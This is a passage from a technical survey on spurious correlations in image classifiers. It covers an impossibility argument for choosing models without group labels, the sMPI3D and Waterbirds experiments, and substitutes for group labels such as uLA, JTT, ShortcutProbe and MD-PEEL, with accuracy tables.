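An invented example shows why. Suppose that objects belong to two equally common classes, and that shape and texture each match the class 90% of the time, independently of each other. Among 1,000 pictures, both features match in 810, only shape in 90, only texture in 90, and neither in 10. There are two possible worlds:

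- In the first, shape keeps its link with the class after deployment, and the link with texture may reverse.
- In the second, texture keeps its link, and the link with shape may reverse.

The group that matters in the first world is the pictures where only shape matches the class. In the second, it is the pictures where only texture matches. Both groups contain the same combinations of shape and texture, with opposite labels. If a classifier sees only these two features, its accuracies on the two groups therefore satisfy

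$$\text{Acc}_{\text{only shape matches}}(f)+\text{Acc}_{\text{only texture matches}}(f)=1.$$

A classifier that always follows shape scores 100% on the group that matters in the first world and 0% in the second. No classifier can score above 50% in both. More training data would not help, because the two worlds have identical training distributions.

The argument also applies to model selection. A score that uses only pictures, class labels and predictions has the same distribution in both worlds, so a selection rule based on it tends to choose the same model in both. Average accuracy, worst-class accuracy and ClassDiff cannot even distinguish a model that follows shape from one that follows texture, because both get 90% of each class right.

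The argument assumes that the data come as a single pool with class labels and nothing else, and that both worlds are possible. Any information that rules out one world removes the difficulty:

- **Group labels.** A person who labels textures as the spurious attribute has already decided that texture should not matter.
- **Known environments.** If texture matches the class 90% of the time in data from one source and 60% in data from another, while shape stays at 90%, shape is the stable feature. This fails if the link with texture is equally strong in every source.
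- **Edits that preserve the class.** If a developer knows that changing the texture leaves the class unchanged, a model whose predictions change with it is relying on the wrong feature.
- **An assumption about learning.** JTT and uLA assume that a briefly trained or simple network picks up the spurious attribute first. EVaLS needs an assumption of a similar kind to infer its environments.

If the assumption about learning is wrong, these methods can favour models the developer doesn't want. In the first world, a helper network that had learned shape would make its mistakes where only texture matches, so selecting models based on those mistakes would favour ones that follow texture.

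Faulty edits can also lower worst-group accuracy. When Alavi neutralised only the background in the watermarked Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 93.4%. It fell to 63.4% when 5% of the edits replaced the bird with one of the other class but kept the old label.

### Combinations missing from the data

Sometimes developers know the attribute, but the validation set has no examples from the groups that matter. This becomes more likely as the number of attributes grows. Ten yes-or-no attributes and two classes give 2,048 groups, and few datasets contain examples of all of them.

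Tsirigotis and colleagues designed sMPI3D, the robotic-arm benchmark from the previous section, to test this case. Shape is the class and colour is the spurious attribute. Six shapes and six colours give 36 combinations, but each shape appears in only two, three, four or five colours in the 180,000 training pictures and 18,000 validation pictures. The 54,000 test pictures cover all the combinations equally.

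The table gives average accuracy over all combinations. The second column is the score of a model that is right only on the familiar combinations.

| Colours per shape | Familiar combinations | ERM | JTT | Logit correction | Group DRO | uLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.3% | 31.2% | 59.6% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 47.7% | 48.9% | 45.0% | 46.0% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 71.9% | 67.8% | 61.7% | 69.7% | 91.1% |
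| 5 | 83.3% | 83.1% | 83.3% | 94.6% | 82.2% | 98.1% |

Group DRO has a colour label for every training picture but never beats ERM, because the missing groups have no examples for it to upweight. Only uLA improves on ERM at every level, although logit correction also does well with five colours.

A further experiment shows why Tsirigotis and colleagues credit the pretraining for this. When they replaced the helper's predictions with the true colours, accuracy was much higher, so the helper had not identified the colours well. uLA's selection criterion also had few of the helper's mistakes to use. A linear classifier on the pretrained features recognised 98.2% of shapes in data like the training set, and a helper that accurate would make about 330 mistakes on the validation set, or about 11 for each of the 30 mismatched pairs of true and predicted shape. The result is therefore evidence for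 better features, not for uLA's way of selecting models.

### A group-free choice that lowered worst-group accuracy

The substitute did no visible harm in the sMPI3D experiment, but *Fisher-Glass Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) reports a case on Waterbirds where a choice made without group labels left the worst group clearly worse off than no intervention. The paper's method looks for a subset of examples on which the evidence for the class is hard to separate from a nuisance, here the background. It then adds a training penalty to increase the information that remains after accounting for the nuisance. A coefficient sets the penalty's strength, and setting it to zero turns the penalty off.

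Mansouri trained a linear classifier on fixed features with five values of the coefficient, then chose between them without group labels:

1. Find the model with the lowest average loss on the validation set.
2. Keep every model whose loss is within one standard error of that value.
3. Among these, choose the model with the most information on its hardest subset, after a correction for uncertainty.

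The table gives test accuracy averaged over five runs. The first row is matched continued training, which has the same starting point and training budget but no penalty.

| How the coefficient was chosen | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 75.5% | 55.7% |
| Fixed at 0.03 | 76.6% | 51.5% |
| Group-free rule | 77.5% | 43.1% |
| Group labels, same shortlist | 77.7% | 44.2% |

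Compared with matched continued training, the group-free rule raised average accuracy by 2.1 points and lowered worst-group accuracy by 12.6 points. Choosing the model with the lowest validation loss gave the same choice in every run, so the information measure is not solely responsible for the drop. Using group labels at step 3 hardly helped, probably because step 2 had already removed most of the better models. A developer who has a few group labels should therefore apply them to all the candidates rather than to a shortlist chosen by average loss.

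Mansouri designed this analysis after seeing earlier test results, and the size of the drop is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 21.6 points. The direction fits the earlier evidence against selecting by average performance. Mansouri recommends setting a required level of information and a limit on validation loss in advance, then using the smallest coefficient that satisfies both. Without such a requirement or a group-labelled set for checking the result, Mansouri recommends a coefficient of zero.

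### Whether an imperfect substitute is better than nothing

The impossibility result rules out a method that works for every dataset, but an imperfect substitute for group labels may still help on most of the data developers encounter. Yang and colleagues' results support this, since selecting models by worst-class accuracy reduced worst-group accuracy far less than selecting them by average accuracy did.

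Alavi provides further evidence from experiments that include ShortcutProbe, a 2025 method that uses class labels on the validation set, and MD-PEEL, Alavi's own method for finding unknown attributes. MD-PEEL compares pictures that are difficult for the network with those it classifies confidently. A vision-language model describes both sets, and a language model turns the differences into hypotheses, such as "the background matters". An image editor then changes the suspected attribute. If the network's output changes more than after irrelevant edits, MD-PEEL uses the edited pictures in training.

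The table gives worst-group accuracy, and its last column gives the best result among group DRO, JTT and DFR. Spawrious is an image benchmark with location as the spurious attribute.

| Dataset | ERM | ShortcutProbe | MD-PEEL with generated edits | Best with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 85.6% | 80.0% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 88.5% | 72.0% | 86.9% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | 82.4% | 42.8% | 89.9% |
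| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | 55.1% | 73.2% | 80.1% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | 32.7% | 46.5% | 44.1% |

Each substitute produces large gains over ERM on some datasets, is never more than about 2 points below it, and does much better on average across all five. ShortcutProbe may have benefited from the balanced validation sets of Waterbirds and UrbanCars, but it also gained 38 points on CelebA, whose validation set is not balanced.

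MD-PEEL's weak point was its editing. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background. On CelebA, MD-PEEL correctly identified gender as the spurious attribute, but an automatic check rejected the edit that would have changed it. When Alavi supplied exact edits for Waterbirds and UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy rose to 93.5% and 94.1%, higher than every method with group labels. MD-PEEL also identified the right attribute on only four of five datasets under a lenient rule and two under a strict one, by a keyword test that Alavi fixed in advance.

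A method that can identify an attribute but not correct for it is still useful, because people can then label examples by that attribute. Once MD-PEEL had pointed to gender on CelebA, a developer would need to label the gender of only a few hundred blond faces to tell a good JTT setting from a very bad one.
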